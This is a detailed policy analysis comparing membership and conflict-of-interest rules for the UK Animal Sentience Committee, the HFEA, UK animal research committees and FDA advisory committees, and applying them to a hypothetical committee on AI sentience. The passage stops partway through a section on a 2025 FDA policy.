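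The Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for rural interests including hunting, complained that the Bill was essentially unchanged since the government introduced it and that nobody had dealt with the concerns about membership (Countryside Alliance, *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, 2021). Its chairman, the Conservative peer Lord Herbert, protested at the "serial rejection" of his colleagues' amendments, including those on the committee's composition (Herbert, *Nick calls for amendments to the Animal Sentience Bill*, 2021). A week later he asked the Lords to record its regret at how the committee was to be established (Herbert, *Nick warns of "serious deficiencies" in the Animal Sentience Bill*, 2021). He declared his position at the Alliance both times.

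None of the membership amendments became law. Lord Mancroft withdrew his proposed ban and Baroness McIntosh never moved her corporation amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Report (Continued)* (2021). When the Bill reached a Commons committee, the Labour MP Kerry McCarthy raised the subject again, quoting a Conservative animal welfare group that wanted "a wide range of leading animal sentience experts" and had views on members' affiliations. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* also gives the case for the Bill as it stood, which was that the committee would have no power to make value judgements and that ministers would have to respond to its findings but not accept them. A bad appointment does less damage if the committee can only advise, but an advisory committee's influence depends mostly on its reputation, so its members still matter a good deal.

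### What happened to the promises

Terms of reference are easier to change than an Act, and Defra changed the committee's terms before it had been running for six months. The *Animal Sentience Committee Terms of Reference* (2023) differs in several ways from the draft that peers saw.

| Subject | Draft shown to peers, November 2021 | Final version, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 to 12 | No number |
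| Reports | Six to eight substantive reports a year expected | No number |
| Full meetings | Four a year, with two-thirds of members present | No number or quorum |
| Spending | Will not exceed £500,000 a year | "Not expected to exceed" £500,000 a year |
| Meaning of sentience | The committee may define it for its own purposes | Permission removed |

Some of these changes may be harmless, and a committee of six has little need for a quorum rule. One change favours the committee, because the final version omits the draft's instruction not to judge whether a policy had struck the right balance between animals and other public interests. But the welfare coalition had called the draft "a floor, not a ceiling", and the minimum number of members was removed less than two years later without a vote in Parliament.

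The final terms fill many of the gaps in section 1. The Secretary of State appoints members through open competition, usually for four years, and may renew the appointment once. The Commissioner for Public Appointments oversees many such posts but does not regulate these, though the minister "will generally adhere" to the Commissioner's guidelines. Existing members may join a recruitment panel as individuals if the minister invites them, but the committee as a body has no say. The minister can dismiss a member for unsatisfactory performance, attendance or conduct, or for a conflict of interest that threatens the integrity of the committee's work.

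Members get £300 a day for 15 to 20 days a year, or up to about £6,000. The chair gets £500 a day for at least 20 days. The chair makes the final decision on what a report contains and recommends, although the report should mention any differences of view. The minister's choice of chair therefore probably matters more than any other appointment, but neither the Act nor the terms set a separate procedure for it.

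### The first six members

Defra advertised for members in May 2022, in a joint round with the older Animal Welfare Committee, which gives Defra scientific advice on request. It wanted seven people for each committee (Defra's *Members of the Animal Welfare Committee and Animal Sentience Committee* (2022)). Applicants needed expertise in veterinary or other relevant science or in animal ethics, and a good knowledge of animal welfare law. Two of the three people on the selection panel were Defra officials, and the advertisement did not yet name the third. One official, Marc Casale, was the deputy director for animal welfare and had appeared beside the minister, Lord Benyon, when MPs took evidence on the Bill (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021)).

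The panel was to discuss possible conflicts with candidates at interview and record them in its advice to ministers. Defra told applicants that many conflicts "can be satisfactorily resolved", though successful candidates might have to give up an interest. It also warned that it might search their past public statements and social media for anything that called their suitability into question. A similar search for an AI sentience committee would turn up a stated position for almost every qualified applicant, and a minister could use it to reject those whose views he disliked.

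On 25 May 2023 the government launched the committee with five new members and a chair, Michael Seals. That was two fewer than Defra had advertised for, and the total of six was below the minimum in the draft. The UK government's *Government delivers manifesto commitments on animal welfare* (2023) calls the committee "fully independent". The members' declarations in Defra's *Animal Sentience Committee Register of members’ interests* (2024) complicate that description.

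| Member | Main post | Other declared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Seals (chair) | Farm owner and company director | Shares in Tesco, BT and Marstons; chairs a company dealing with fallen livestock |
| Richard Bennett | Agricultural economist, University of Reading | Trustee of two animal welfare charities; paid occasional reviewer for Defra |
| Richard Cooper | Vet, employed by Map of Ag | Unpaid advice to an RSPCA standards group; a friend with interests in a cattle TB test |
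| Penny Hawkins | Head of the RSPCA's Animals in Science Department | Independent member of a university's animal ethics body |
| Anna Meredith | Professor, Keele University | Board member of a zoological society; a friendship with the government's chief veterinary officer |
| Christine Nicol | Royal Veterinary College | Research grants from egg and poultry firms, Defra, the RSPCA and others |

Every member on the list has a tie of some kind, as one would expect of people who know about animals. The chair is a farmer, and one member works for Britain's best-known animal charity. The peers' fears about activists and the welfare groups' fears about farmers both came partly true, but neither activists nor farmers gained control of the committee.

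We can also apply the failed amendments to these six people. Baroness McIntosh's reserved seats would have changed little, since the committee already had vets, a farm owner and a trustee of the Humane Slaughter Association. The committee would also roughly have met Baroness Hayman's request for veterinary, agricultural and ethical expertise. The effect of the Mancroft ban would have depended on whether the RSPCA promotes animal rights, a phrase the amendment didn't define. If it does, the ban would have excluded Hawkins because of her job and Nicol because of her research grants. It might also have excluded Cooper, if giving free advice counts as an affiliation. The ban would not have covered the egg companies' grants to Nicol's laboratories.

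In April 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee still had its original six members. The UK government had announced appointments from a 2025 recruitment round, but these were to the Animal Welfare Committee.

### How the rules treat their interests

Defra's rules treat animal protection societies the same way as the farming industry, research bodies and the veterinary profession. Members must declare any job, consultancy, fees or shares in these areas, whatever their value. They must also declare money that goes to their laboratory rather than to them, such as a company grant that pays for a member of staff. Members who are unsure about an interest should ask whether a reasonable member of the public would think it might influence them.

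Members differ in how much detail they declare. Nicol lists funders going back to 2003, along with a village hall trusteeship and a Sealyham terrier. Hawkins has one line for the RSPCA and two more for other posts. Nicol's entry shows that egg producers funded her research, but not how much each paid or when, so readers can't tell a large recent grant from a small one 20 years ago.

The rules are much weaker once a member has declared an interest. At each meeting, members say whether they have an interest in the matter under discussion, and those who do decide, in consultation with whoever is chairing, whether to leave. No interest requires them to leave. The only firm exclusion is that members who have advised a department on a policy through another of Defra's expert committees may not help scrutinise a related policy. That wording doesn't cover Bennett's paid reviews for Defra, although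 they could also put him in the position of judging work he had helped with.

There is also a private register. A member with a confidential contract should first try to agree a public entry with the other party. If that fails, she should ask its permission to tell the committee's secretariat in confidence, and the secretariat keeps this off the public record. Defra does not explain what happens if the other party refuses both requests.

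### Independence from Defra

Defra's minister appoints the committee's members, and the department pays them and staffs the secretariat, which also handles recruitment and reappointment. A senior Defra official oversees spending and manages conflicts of interest and complaints. Complaints escalated beyond the chair go to Defra's adjudicator and then to the department's top civil servant.

The fees are too small to buy much loyalty. Twenty days' work from each of the six people would cost £40,000 in total, less than a tenth of the expected maximum budget. Reappointment is a more plausible source of pressure. Under the 2022 advertisement, it is at ministers' discretion and depends on satisfactory annual appraisals. The five members who joined in May 2023 will reach the end of their usual terms in May 2027, and anyone who wants another four years has some reason to avoid displeasing the department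 before then.

The committee does, however, choose which policies to examine, and it publishes its reports without needing anyone's approval. Some peers wanted to require the Secretary of State's written consent before certain reports. Baroness Jones, a Green peer, found it baffling that a body should have to ask permission from the people it was scrutinising (Jones (2021), in *My amendment 20 to the Animal Welfare Bill*). The requirement did not become law. If a department refuses to help with a report, the committee can say so there. Seals wrote in *The role of the Animal Sentience Committee* (2024) that he and his colleagues intended "to guard our independence" while giving the government useful and constructive criticism.

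By April 2026 the committee had published ten reports. Several concern Defra's own policies, including those on veterinary medicines, the XL Bully ban and pet imports. Others cover housing law and online safety, where few ministers would have expected questions about animals. The choice of subjects is only limited evidence of independence. A committee that wanted to please Defra could have avoided its policies, but it could also have reviewed them gently.

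The committee produced ten reports in almost three years. At the rate Defra described to peers, it would have produced at least 17. The shortfall isn't surprising, because the committee has only half to three-quarters of the members promised in the draft. A minister can reduce scrutiny by appointing fewer experts, without having to choose friendly ones.

The committee's website links to six government responses. Two of the reports without a linked response, on veterinary medicines and on low-welfare activities abroad, came out by May 2024. Ministers have three months to respond, so both responses were due long before April 2026. The website may just be incomplete, since ministers respond through written statements to Parliament. Even so, the public shouldn't have to search the parliamentary record to check whether ministers met the deadline.

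The committee has also written seven letters, some on large subjects. In March 2026 it gave its opinion on the government's animal welfare strategy in a letter to a committee of MPs (Animal Sentience Committee, 2026). A letter is quicker to write than a report, but the duty to respond in Parliament applies to reports. By writing a letter, the committee gave up its main power over ministers on a policy that affects almost every animal in its remit.

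### If the remit covered AI

Rost thought the committee could in principle be extended to AI, but this would take a new Act. The Secretary of State can add more invertebrates, but not machines, to the list of sentient animals by regulation.

The harder problem is that the committee doesn't investigate sentience. Parliament gave it a list of animals, whereas an AI committee would have to help write the list. Nobody has that job permanently, even for animals. Octopuses and crabs were added to the Bill in 2021 after Birch led a review of the evidence. In November 2026 the philosopher Walter Veit and 125 other academics and professionals asked Defra's ministers for a clear process for considering other groups. Veit (2026) writes in *Breaking News* that evidence of sentience in some insects is growing, but that no established process determines when it should lead to a formal review. A committee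 that took on this work for AI would need consciousness scientists, philosophers and people who understand how language models work internally. None of the six current members has a post in any of those fields.

The conflict rules would also work less well for an AI committee, because they suit an industry of many small businesses. Seals owns one farm among many thousands, and a report that made livestock farming slightly more expensive would cost him little and barely change his position against other farmers. An AI committee member with shares in Anthropic or Google would have a stake in one of the few companies the committee was advising on. She would have to recuse herself from most meetings, and two or three members like her would leave a committee of six with only three or four people.

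Two exemptions that make sense for farming would have to be dropped or changed for AI. Members don't have to declare shares that they hold through an investment fund they can't influence. An ordinary share fund holds very little in farms but can hold a lot in a few technology companies. Banning everyone with a pension would be unreasonable, but the committee could ask members to declare funds that specialise in technology. Members also don't have to look for links between companies. That is reasonable when there are hundreds of feed suppliers and egg packers, but there are few large AI developers, and the secretariat could quickly map links such as the one between Microsoft and Anthropic.

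The private register would also be riskier for an AI committee, because people who test or advise on unreleased AI models often sign confidentiality agreements. Under Defra's procedure, the company could decide whether the public learned of the contract. A stricter rule would make disclosure a condition of appointment, so a candidate whose client refused to allow it could not serve.

Members are paid a daily fee, so they need another income. Animal experts usually get it from a university, a veterinary practice or a charity, but AI experts could well get it from a developer. The model welfare post that Anthropic advertised pays about 40 times what a committee member can earn.

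An AI sentience committee would also have difficulty getting evidence. The present committee studies how civil servants reached a decision, and most of the papers it needs are in government offices, but the evidence about an AI system is mostly inside the company that built it. Defra's terms call for other departments to cooperate but give the committee no power over a private firm. The committee could report that a developer had refused to help, but that would be a mild penalty.

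An AI committee would probably belong to the technology ministry, which also tries to attract investment from AI companies. Defra has a similar double role with farmers, but no single farmer can threaten to move a large part of the industry abroad. If the law establishing the AI committee copied section 1, a technology minister worried about such a threat could legally fill the committee with scientists who already thought AI sentience impossible. These scientists might have no financial ties to any developer and nothing to put on the register.

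## UK embryo and animal research bodies: limits on seats for practitioners

Parliament limited who could join two older bodies, though it set no limits for the Animal Sentience Committee. In 1986 it created a committee to advise on animal experiments, and in 1990 it created an authority to license fertility clinics and embryo research. Both laws gave seats to people who did such work but restricted how many they could hold. The limit on the animal research committee lasted until 2012, and the limit on the fertility and embryo authority is still in force.

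### The embryo authority

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) grew out of an inquiry the government set up in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, records the belief at the time that the issues went beyond medical ethics and needed scrutiny by society as a whole. *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)* (Cave, 2023) recounts that the inquiry recommended a licensing body, which led to the creation of the HFEA.

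Under Schedule 1 of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, headed *The Authority*, the Secretary of State for Health appoints every member. The schedule restricts the choice by picking out three groups:

- anyone who is or has been a registered doctor
- anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body
- anyone who is or has been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind, or who took an active part in deciding to do so

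Nobody in these groups may be chair or deputy chair. People from these groups must fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other seats, and the first two groups must each hold at least one seat.

The words "has been" mean there is no cooling-off period. A doctor who retired 30 years ago still counts as a practitioner, even if she never worked in fertility. The government's recruitment pack, *Members of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* (2026), is less clear. It says professionals cannot apply for lay posts, but describes doctors and people who work with embryos only in the present tense. A retired embryologist could think she was eligible for a lay seat, although the Act would count her towards the limit.

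Ministers appear to have given practitioners as many seats as the law allows. HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025) list eight lay and five professional members present in July 2025, with one member absent. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026) list nine lay and four professional members, with a different member absent. If the membership stayed the same, there were nine lay members and five professionals in total. The chair and deputy chair must be lay, which leaves seven lay members and five professionals in the twelve ordinary seats, where a sixth professional would have broken the rule.

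The Act also requires a member with a direct or indirect interest in a licence to disclose that interest and normally to take no part in the decision. If she takes part anyway, the decision has no legal effect. The Animal Sentience Committee lets members choose whether to recuse themselves.

### Why limit practitioners' seats

A cap is useful when a question affects a whole industry and recusal would remove too many people. A fertility doctor can easily sit out a decision about her own clinic, one of 134 licensed centres at the end of 2025. But if all fertility doctors left whenever the HFEA discussed rules for clinics in general, it would lose most of its technical knowledge. A cap lets them stay but means they must persuade some lay members. The minimum of one third guards against a minister appointing people who can't follow the science.

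Another reason for a lay majority in embryo research applies less well to AI. Whether society should allow experiments on embryos is largely a question of values, on which doctors have no special authority. Whether an AI system is a sentience candidate is more of a scientific question, and Birch would give it to experts. An AI sentience committee could still limit the seats held by developers' employees, because of their financial interest, and give most of the other seats to independent scientists and philosophers instead of members of the public.

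### From a cap to no cap in animal research

The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* created the Animal Procedures Committee, with a chair and at least twelve other members. Of the members other than the chair, at least half had to be people who neither held a licence for animal experiments nor had held one in the previous six years. At least two-thirds had to be doctors, vets or people with an approved biological background, and at least one had to be a lawyer. The Secretary of State also had to consider whether the committee adequately represented animal welfare.

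This limit was looser than the HFEA's. Licence-holders could fill half the ordinary seats, and a scientist stopped counting towards that half six years after giving up her licence. The chair could also be a licence-holder. Hansard (1986) records government amendments that raised the minimum number of other members from eleven to twelve and excluded the chair from the calculation. A committee of the minimum size could therefore have had six licence-holders in its twelve ordinary seats and a seventh as chair, giving them a majority of seven votes out of thirteen.

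The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* replaced these rules. The Secretary of State now appoints the chair and other members and decides how long they serve. The regulations set no minimum size for the committee, require no particular expertise and do not limit the number of licence-holders. When giving advice, the committee must consider both the legitimate needs of science and industry and the protection of animals, but this duty does not extend to its membership. Its legal name is the Committee for the Protection of Animals Used for Scientific Purposes, and it has operated as the Animals in Science Committee since January 2013. In June 2026 ministers brought forward further changes to the law on animal experiments. Westminster Brief's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) quotes the minister as calling them "technical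 amendments".

The committee still includes people who are not animal researchers, even though the cap is gone. *Appointments to the Animals in Science Committee* (2026) announced six new members in April, all for three-year terms, bringing the total to 16. The new members are a cancer scientist, an evolutionary biologist, a theologian, a lecturer in food marketing, a lecturer in computing for animals and a research manager at the charity Replacing Animal Research. But the minister chose this mix, and a successor could legally choose a very different one.

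Sally Robinson, who chairs the Animals in Science Committee, spent most of her career at the drug company AstraZeneca, where she ran the animal sciences team and held the site's licence, according to the committee's *Membership* page. A rule like the HFEA's would bar her from the chair for life. The page lists the toxicologist Carl Westmoreland as retired, but the committee's register of interests, updated in May, lists him as working part time for Unilever.

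Other members have opposing commercial interests. Dharaminder Singh works for CN Bio, which makes organ-on-a-chip devices, small lab models of human organs that can replace some animal tests. The company could gain from tighter limits on animal research. The register doesn't list which members hold licences for animal experiments, so readers can't check whether the committee would meet the 1986 rule.

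Birch, who sits on this committee, declares current or recent research funding from Google Research and Microsoft Research, without giving amounts or dates. The funding has little to do with laboratory animals, but on an AI sentience committee he would be assessing the products of two companies that had funded his research. A strict ban on developer funding could exclude him for these grants alone, however an official judged his small part in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*.

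Members with useful knowledge can also have undeclared interests. The Animals in Science Committee's *Minutes of the 50th Meeting* (2026) record that no member declared a conflict of interest at the March meeting. Later in the meeting, officials described plans to endorse industry-led standards for experiments on decapods, and one member offered help from their own establishment. The offer could speed up the work, but it could also let the member's employer help write standards that it would later have to meet.

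### Complaints about both bodies

In the 1990s, critics of the two bodies complained that the people in the other seats were not real outsiders. In a House of Commons motion, *Composition Of The Animals Procedures Committee*, Cohen (1995) said that 11 of the committee's 14 members had current or recent involvement in the "vivisection industry". If the committee was following the 1986 Act, at least four of those 11 had held no licence in the previous six years. The Act's limit was based on licences, and a person can work for a testing company or campaign for animal research without one.

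Cohen's eleven must include Anthony Suckling of the RSPCA, because Cohen said the other three members had backgrounds in philosophy or law. He counted Suckling as an insider because Suckling had experimented on animals until 1991, but the RSPCA campaigned for animals. The Animal Procedures Committee later took the view that members served as individuals and did not represent organisations.

Another Commons motion, *Reform Of The Human Fertilisation And Embryology Authority* (Alton, 1994), claimed that none of the HFEA's 21 members believed in protecting embryos from destructive experiments. The legal limit could not have prevented members from all agreeing on this main moral question, because it applies only to occupation, and a lay member can support embryo research as strongly as any doctor. In 1992, a peer asked why the HFEA included an actress and a Bank of England official but no lay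 moral philosopher. The minister replied that the government had carefully considered the mix of skills (Hansard, 1992).

People also worry that lay members will defer to the doctors, which would make a lay majority of little use. This is hard to test at the HFEA because its *Standing orders* (2026) say that members usually seek consensus and that the minutes shouldn't normally record who said what or how each person voted. The HFEA publishes recordings of its meetings, so a researcher could count how often lay members disagree with the professionals. Without such research, an agreed decision could mean either that the doctors persuaded the lay members or that the lay members didn't feel able to object.

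Practitioners could make the opposite complaint, that lay members can outvote them on technical matters. Five professionals who all thought a technique unsafe could lose to nine lay members. The March 2026 minutes don't show such a split. Members said the mix of lay and professional members worked well on the committee that approves genetic tests on embryos, though they were judging their own arrangements. They also pointed to the outside experts who advise that committee, and rejected a proposal to bring in extra members from outside the HFEA. Expert advisers make lay members less likely to misunderstand the science, but a majority could still ignore it.

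A critic in the Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* thought the HFEA had failed at its job and wanted a separate national bioethics committee. The committee would have an inclusive membership and advise on ethics without making policy. Like Birch's two panels, this would reduce the need for one group to be good at both technical and ethical judgements.

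### A committee of twelve

A hypothetical AI sentience committee has twelve members, including the chair and deputy chair. Developers' employees count as the practitioners, everyone attends, and a simple majority decides.

| Rule copied | Most developer employees | Could they pass a motion alone? | Could they block one alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFEA, 1990 | 4 | No | No |
| Animal Procedures Committee, 1986 | 5, or 6 if one is the chair | Only if there are 6 and the chair has a casting vote | Only if there are 6 |
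| Animals in Science Committee, 2012 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

If a government copied the HFEA's rule for a committee of twelve, the chair and deputy chair couldn't be practitioners. Practitioners would have to fill at least a third but fewer than half of the other ten seats, which means exactly four. The four employees in those seats would need three allies to win a vote, or two if one ally was the chair, because the HFEA gives its chair a casting vote in a tie.

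Under the 1986 rule, at least six of the eleven members other than the chair would have to be outsiders. Employees could hold the other five seats and the chair, which would give them six of the twelve votes. That is enough to block any motion, and if the chair had a casting vote, the employees could also pass their own. The Act actually required at least thirteen members, so a committee of twelve was not possible, but on a committee of thirteen the insiders could have had an outright majority.

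These results change if people miss meetings. The HFEA can do business with a third of its members present. Under the same rule, a committee of twelve would need only four, so the four employees could form a quorum by themselves. The HFEA's standing orders allow its chair to stop a vote when practitioners make up most of the quorum, but don't require her to. An AI committee could forbid votes unless most of the people present were independent of developers.

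Employees' influence also depends on the voting rule. If the committee needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes out of twelve, it would take five employees to block a finding. If it worked by consensus, one determined employee could delay or weaken a report.

The definition of a practitioner may matter as much as the number of seats. If the law followed the HFEA's wording and counted anyone who had ever built AI models, university computer scientists would compete with developers' employees for the four seats. A government could fill all four with academics and still meet the minimum. Birch would probably count as an outsider despite his grants from Google and Microsoft, because the wording covers people who fund or commission research but not those who only receive funding.

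## US drug advisory committees: how conflicts are screened and waived

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, has more than 30 advisory committees. They consider questions such as whether the FDA should approve a new drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Britain's embryo law limits how many seats doctors and embryo researchers can hold, whatever is on the agenda, while the FDA relies more on checking its advisers' finances before each meeting.

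The two FDA committees that deal with opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one who represents consumers, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. Most are "special government employees", who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. The criminal conflict-of-interest law that covers full-time officials also applies to them.

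### What a member discloses

Before a meeting, each committee member fills in a confidential form about interests related to the meeting's topic. Members list their investments, jobs (including any they are still negotiating), consulting work, contracts and grants, as well as the financial interests of their spouses, dependent children and business partners. They also report speaking, writing and expert witness work from the past 12 months.

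FDA staff rely on what a committee member tells them about her interests. They told GAO that they don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. They would therefore probably miss an omission, whether or not it was deliberate.

### What the criminal law forbids

Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a section of the US criminal code, a government employee may not take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which she has a financial interest. The ban also applies if the interest belongs to her spouse, minor child, business partner or employer, or to an organisation with which she is negotiating a job. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, part of a 1992 report by the Institute of Medicine, points out that the statute doesn't distinguish between large and small interests. Regulations now exempt some interests.

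The rule about employers affects many academics. If a meeting could affect a drug company's research contract with a member's university, the law can treat the university's interest as the member's own, even if she has no role in the contract. FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014) also defines a particular matter as one that focuses on the interests of specific people or companies, or of an identifiable class of them. An application to sell one drug clearly qualifies, and so can a rule for all the makers of a type of drug.

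The law lets the FDA appoint someone with company ties to an advisory committee but bars that person from taking part when those ties matter. Officials can judge this only once they know the meeting's agenda.

### When there is only an appearance of conflict

A member can also have a tie that the criminal law doesn't cover but that would make a reasonable person doubt her impartiality, such as a close relationship with someone at the company under review. The FDA calls this an "appearance issue", and a tie that ended more than a year ago can still create one. Officials may exclude the member, or authorise her to take part if the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern.

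The FDA publishes its waivers for financial conflicts but not these authorisations, which officials say ethics regulations generally prohibit it from publishing. Yet it seems to use authorisations more often than waivers. Members of its drug committees received 87 authorisations in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, and 51 waivers over nearly the same period.

Ties to charities and patient groups are particularly easy to miss. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received drug company money that year. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review.

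They found these ties through web searches and groups' donor lists. Because they assumed that a group without a donor list had no company money, the true share could be higher. They couldn't tell how many of the ties the FDA already knew about, but the part of the FDA's form that covers such ties is headed "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form, and has instructions that don't mention organisational links.

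### Recusal, waiver and publication

Once officials have found a financial conflict, they can recuse the member or seek a waiver. The law allows a waiver on either of two grounds:

- the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of her work
- the need for her services outweighs the potential for a conflict

A waiver leaves the conflict in place but, as the National Academies explain, protects the member from criminal liability for taking part.

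The FDA must normally post a waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. The waiver lists the type of interest, the company, the value as a range, such as $25,001 to $50,000, and the reasons for granting it. If officials learn of a conflict late, they must post the waiver by the day of the meeting. A member who won't agree to publication can't take part. The waiver template also has a "non-voting" box, so officials can let a conflicted member join the discussion without voting.

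The FDA granted one such waiver for a meeting in January 2025 on an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. The member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. Officials said that they needed the member's expertise and that the stock was worth less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. They posted the waiver 18 days before the meeting.

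Guest speakers fill in a similar form but don't need a waiver. If a guest has a conflict, the FDA can withdraw the invitation or let the guest speak after declaring it to the meeting. A guest can therefore supply knowledge the committee lacks without having a say in its decision.

### The industry's own seat

Many committees also have one non-voting member who represents industry. Federal law requires drug committees to include a representative of manufacturers' interests who is not directly affected by the matter under discussion. Industry representatives don't usually lead the discussion, but they give their views alongside the other panelists, according to MedTech Dive.

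The conflict rules don't apply to the industry representative, because her job is to speak for an interest. An ordinary member owes the agency her own independent judgement, even if she has a waiver. The industry representative's role is more transparent in one way, since everyone in the room knows whose side she is on. A voting member with a waiver can do more to change the result, and the public is more likely to think of her as neutral.

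### From the 1992 report to the 2012 law

In December 1991 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked an Institute of Medicine committee to solve the agency's conflict of interest problem. Companies had come to depend on academic researchers to develop and test their products, so the experts the FDA wanted often worked with firms it regulated. The committee reported in 1992 that the law covered so many kinds of tie that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched". The FDA had to consider waivers for almost every meeting. But the committee found no evidence that many members took part in decisions in which they had significant personal stakes.

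Some of the waivers were still hard to defend. In September 1991 a panel discussed whether Prozac and other antidepressants made patients suicidal. One member's university had research grants of about $100,000 each from several antidepressant makers, and two more pending from Eli Lilly, which made Prozac. The FDA granted waivers on the ground that members' interests were insubstantial. The Institute's committee found that reason difficult to reconcile with the facts.

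In another case that year, a consultant reviewed a firm's treatment for scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin, while negotiating to join a trial of a rival treatment. The FDA, not a company, was paying for that trial, so officials saw no conflict. The firm accused him of bias, and the health department's inspector general investigated whether anyone had broken the law. A consciousness scientist whose test for sentience competes with the one under review would be in a similar position, even if she had never taken money from a developer.

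The Institute treated "intellectual bias" as a separate problem and said less about it. The FDA had taken away one member's vote at a meeting on breast implants because his statements to the media made officials doubt that he could be objective, or that the public would see him that way.

The rules then required more disclosure and, for a few years, became stricter. A 1997 law allowed waivers on drug panels only if the panel needed the member's "essential expertise" and the FDA disclosed the conflict. In 2002 the agency drafted a policy to disclose more about conflicts at meetings on particular products. In 2007, after bad publicity, Congress extended the conflict rules to all FDA committees and capped the share of meeting places that could go to people with waivers. The cap fell by five percentage points each year until 2012.

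Two studies that GAO reviewed found that waivers became less common, and linked the decline after 2008 to the new law. But the FDA had trouble filling seats, according to Citeline's *Conflict Over Conflicts*. In 2012 Congress removed the limit and the "essential expertise" condition.

Waivers did not become common again. From 2015 to 2024, the number granted each year ranged from zero to almost 4% of the number of participants. GAO's earlier review, *FDA Advisory Committees*, found that about 16% of the people at 83 meetings in 2004 and 2006 had permission to take part despite a conflict or the appearance of one. That count is broader, so the real fall is smaller than it looks. Still, the FDA now seems able to run its committees with few waivers, even without a legal cap.

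### Whether conflict-free committees are possible

While Congress was tightening the rules, the FDA paid a consulting firm, Eastern Research Group, to study the link between conflicts and expertise. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) measured the expertise of members of 16 recent committees and compared it with the waivers they had received and the money involved.

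Members with waivers had a median financial interest of $14,500, according to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*. More experienced members were more likely to have waivers, but members with greater expertise did not have larger financial interests. The consultants concluded that committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible for some subjects (Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*). They also thought a ban would probably exclude many of the best-qualified candidates (The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers*).

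FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reports that several public interest groups reanalysed the data and told the FDA it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. One of them, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, said the data showed "just the opposite" of the agency's claim that advisers with waivers had greater expertise, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). Both sides had a stake in the result, since the FDA was already granting waivers when it commissioned the study and the groups were campaigning against them.

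The groups were right that the comparison can't prove much about feasibility, because it describes the people the FDA had appointed and provides little information about those it had overlooked. A long career also gives a researcher more time to develop company ties, so experience and waivers could be correlated even if many equally experienced people had no ties. FDA officials thought word of mouth was the best way to recruit, but GAO noted in 2008 that this method could produce only a limited number of candidates.

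However, FDA staff and former members told GAO that the agency and the companies wanted the same leading experts. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, calls this the "shared pool" dilemma. It makes the consultants' claim about cost believable, since the agency would have to approach and screen more people. If, as the consultants found, members with larger stakes had no more expertise than the rest, the FDA could refuse waivers for the largest stakes and lose little expertise.

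### What GAO counted in 2026

GAO's 2026 review has the best recent data on how often the FDA uses these powers. It focused on the two opioid committees and included figures for 17 other committees in the FDA's drug centre for comparison. Cancer drugs account for nearly half of the recusals and waivers among those 17.

| Committees | Meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
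| Opioids (two committees), June 2018 to May 2025 | 17 | 496 | 15 | 1 |
| Cancer drugs, June 2018 to September 2024 | 26 | 673 | 57 | 24 |
| The other 16 drug committees, same period | 81 | 1,893 | 66 | 27 |

The opioid committees lost an average of less than one member per meeting, out of about 29 invited. The cancer committee recused about 8% of those it invited and granted waivers equal to almost 4% of invitations, so the great majority could still take part without a waiver.

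These low numbers don't prove that most experts are free of ties. GAO did not examine how the FDA appoints members, so the figures exclude anyone the agency never considered because of their connections. The figures also depend on what members chose to disclose, and the FDA has admitted to some errors in its annual reports. The recusal count includes members who withdrew voluntarily.

GAO's main criticism was that the public can't see how the FDA decides who has a conflict. Until 2019 the FDA published guidance with a ten-step method for doing this. It withdrew the guidance to update it, and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required new guidance. GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the new guidance, post its current method in the meantime, and explain publicly how officials screen guest speakers. The FDA's parent department agreed with all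 three recommendations.

### The 2025 policy and the new expert panels

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees to its advisory committees "where statutorily allowed". Commissioner Marty Makary said that having them as members showed "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". Company employees could still attend meetings and present their views. The policy allowed rare exceptions if only a company's employee had the necessary scientific expertise.

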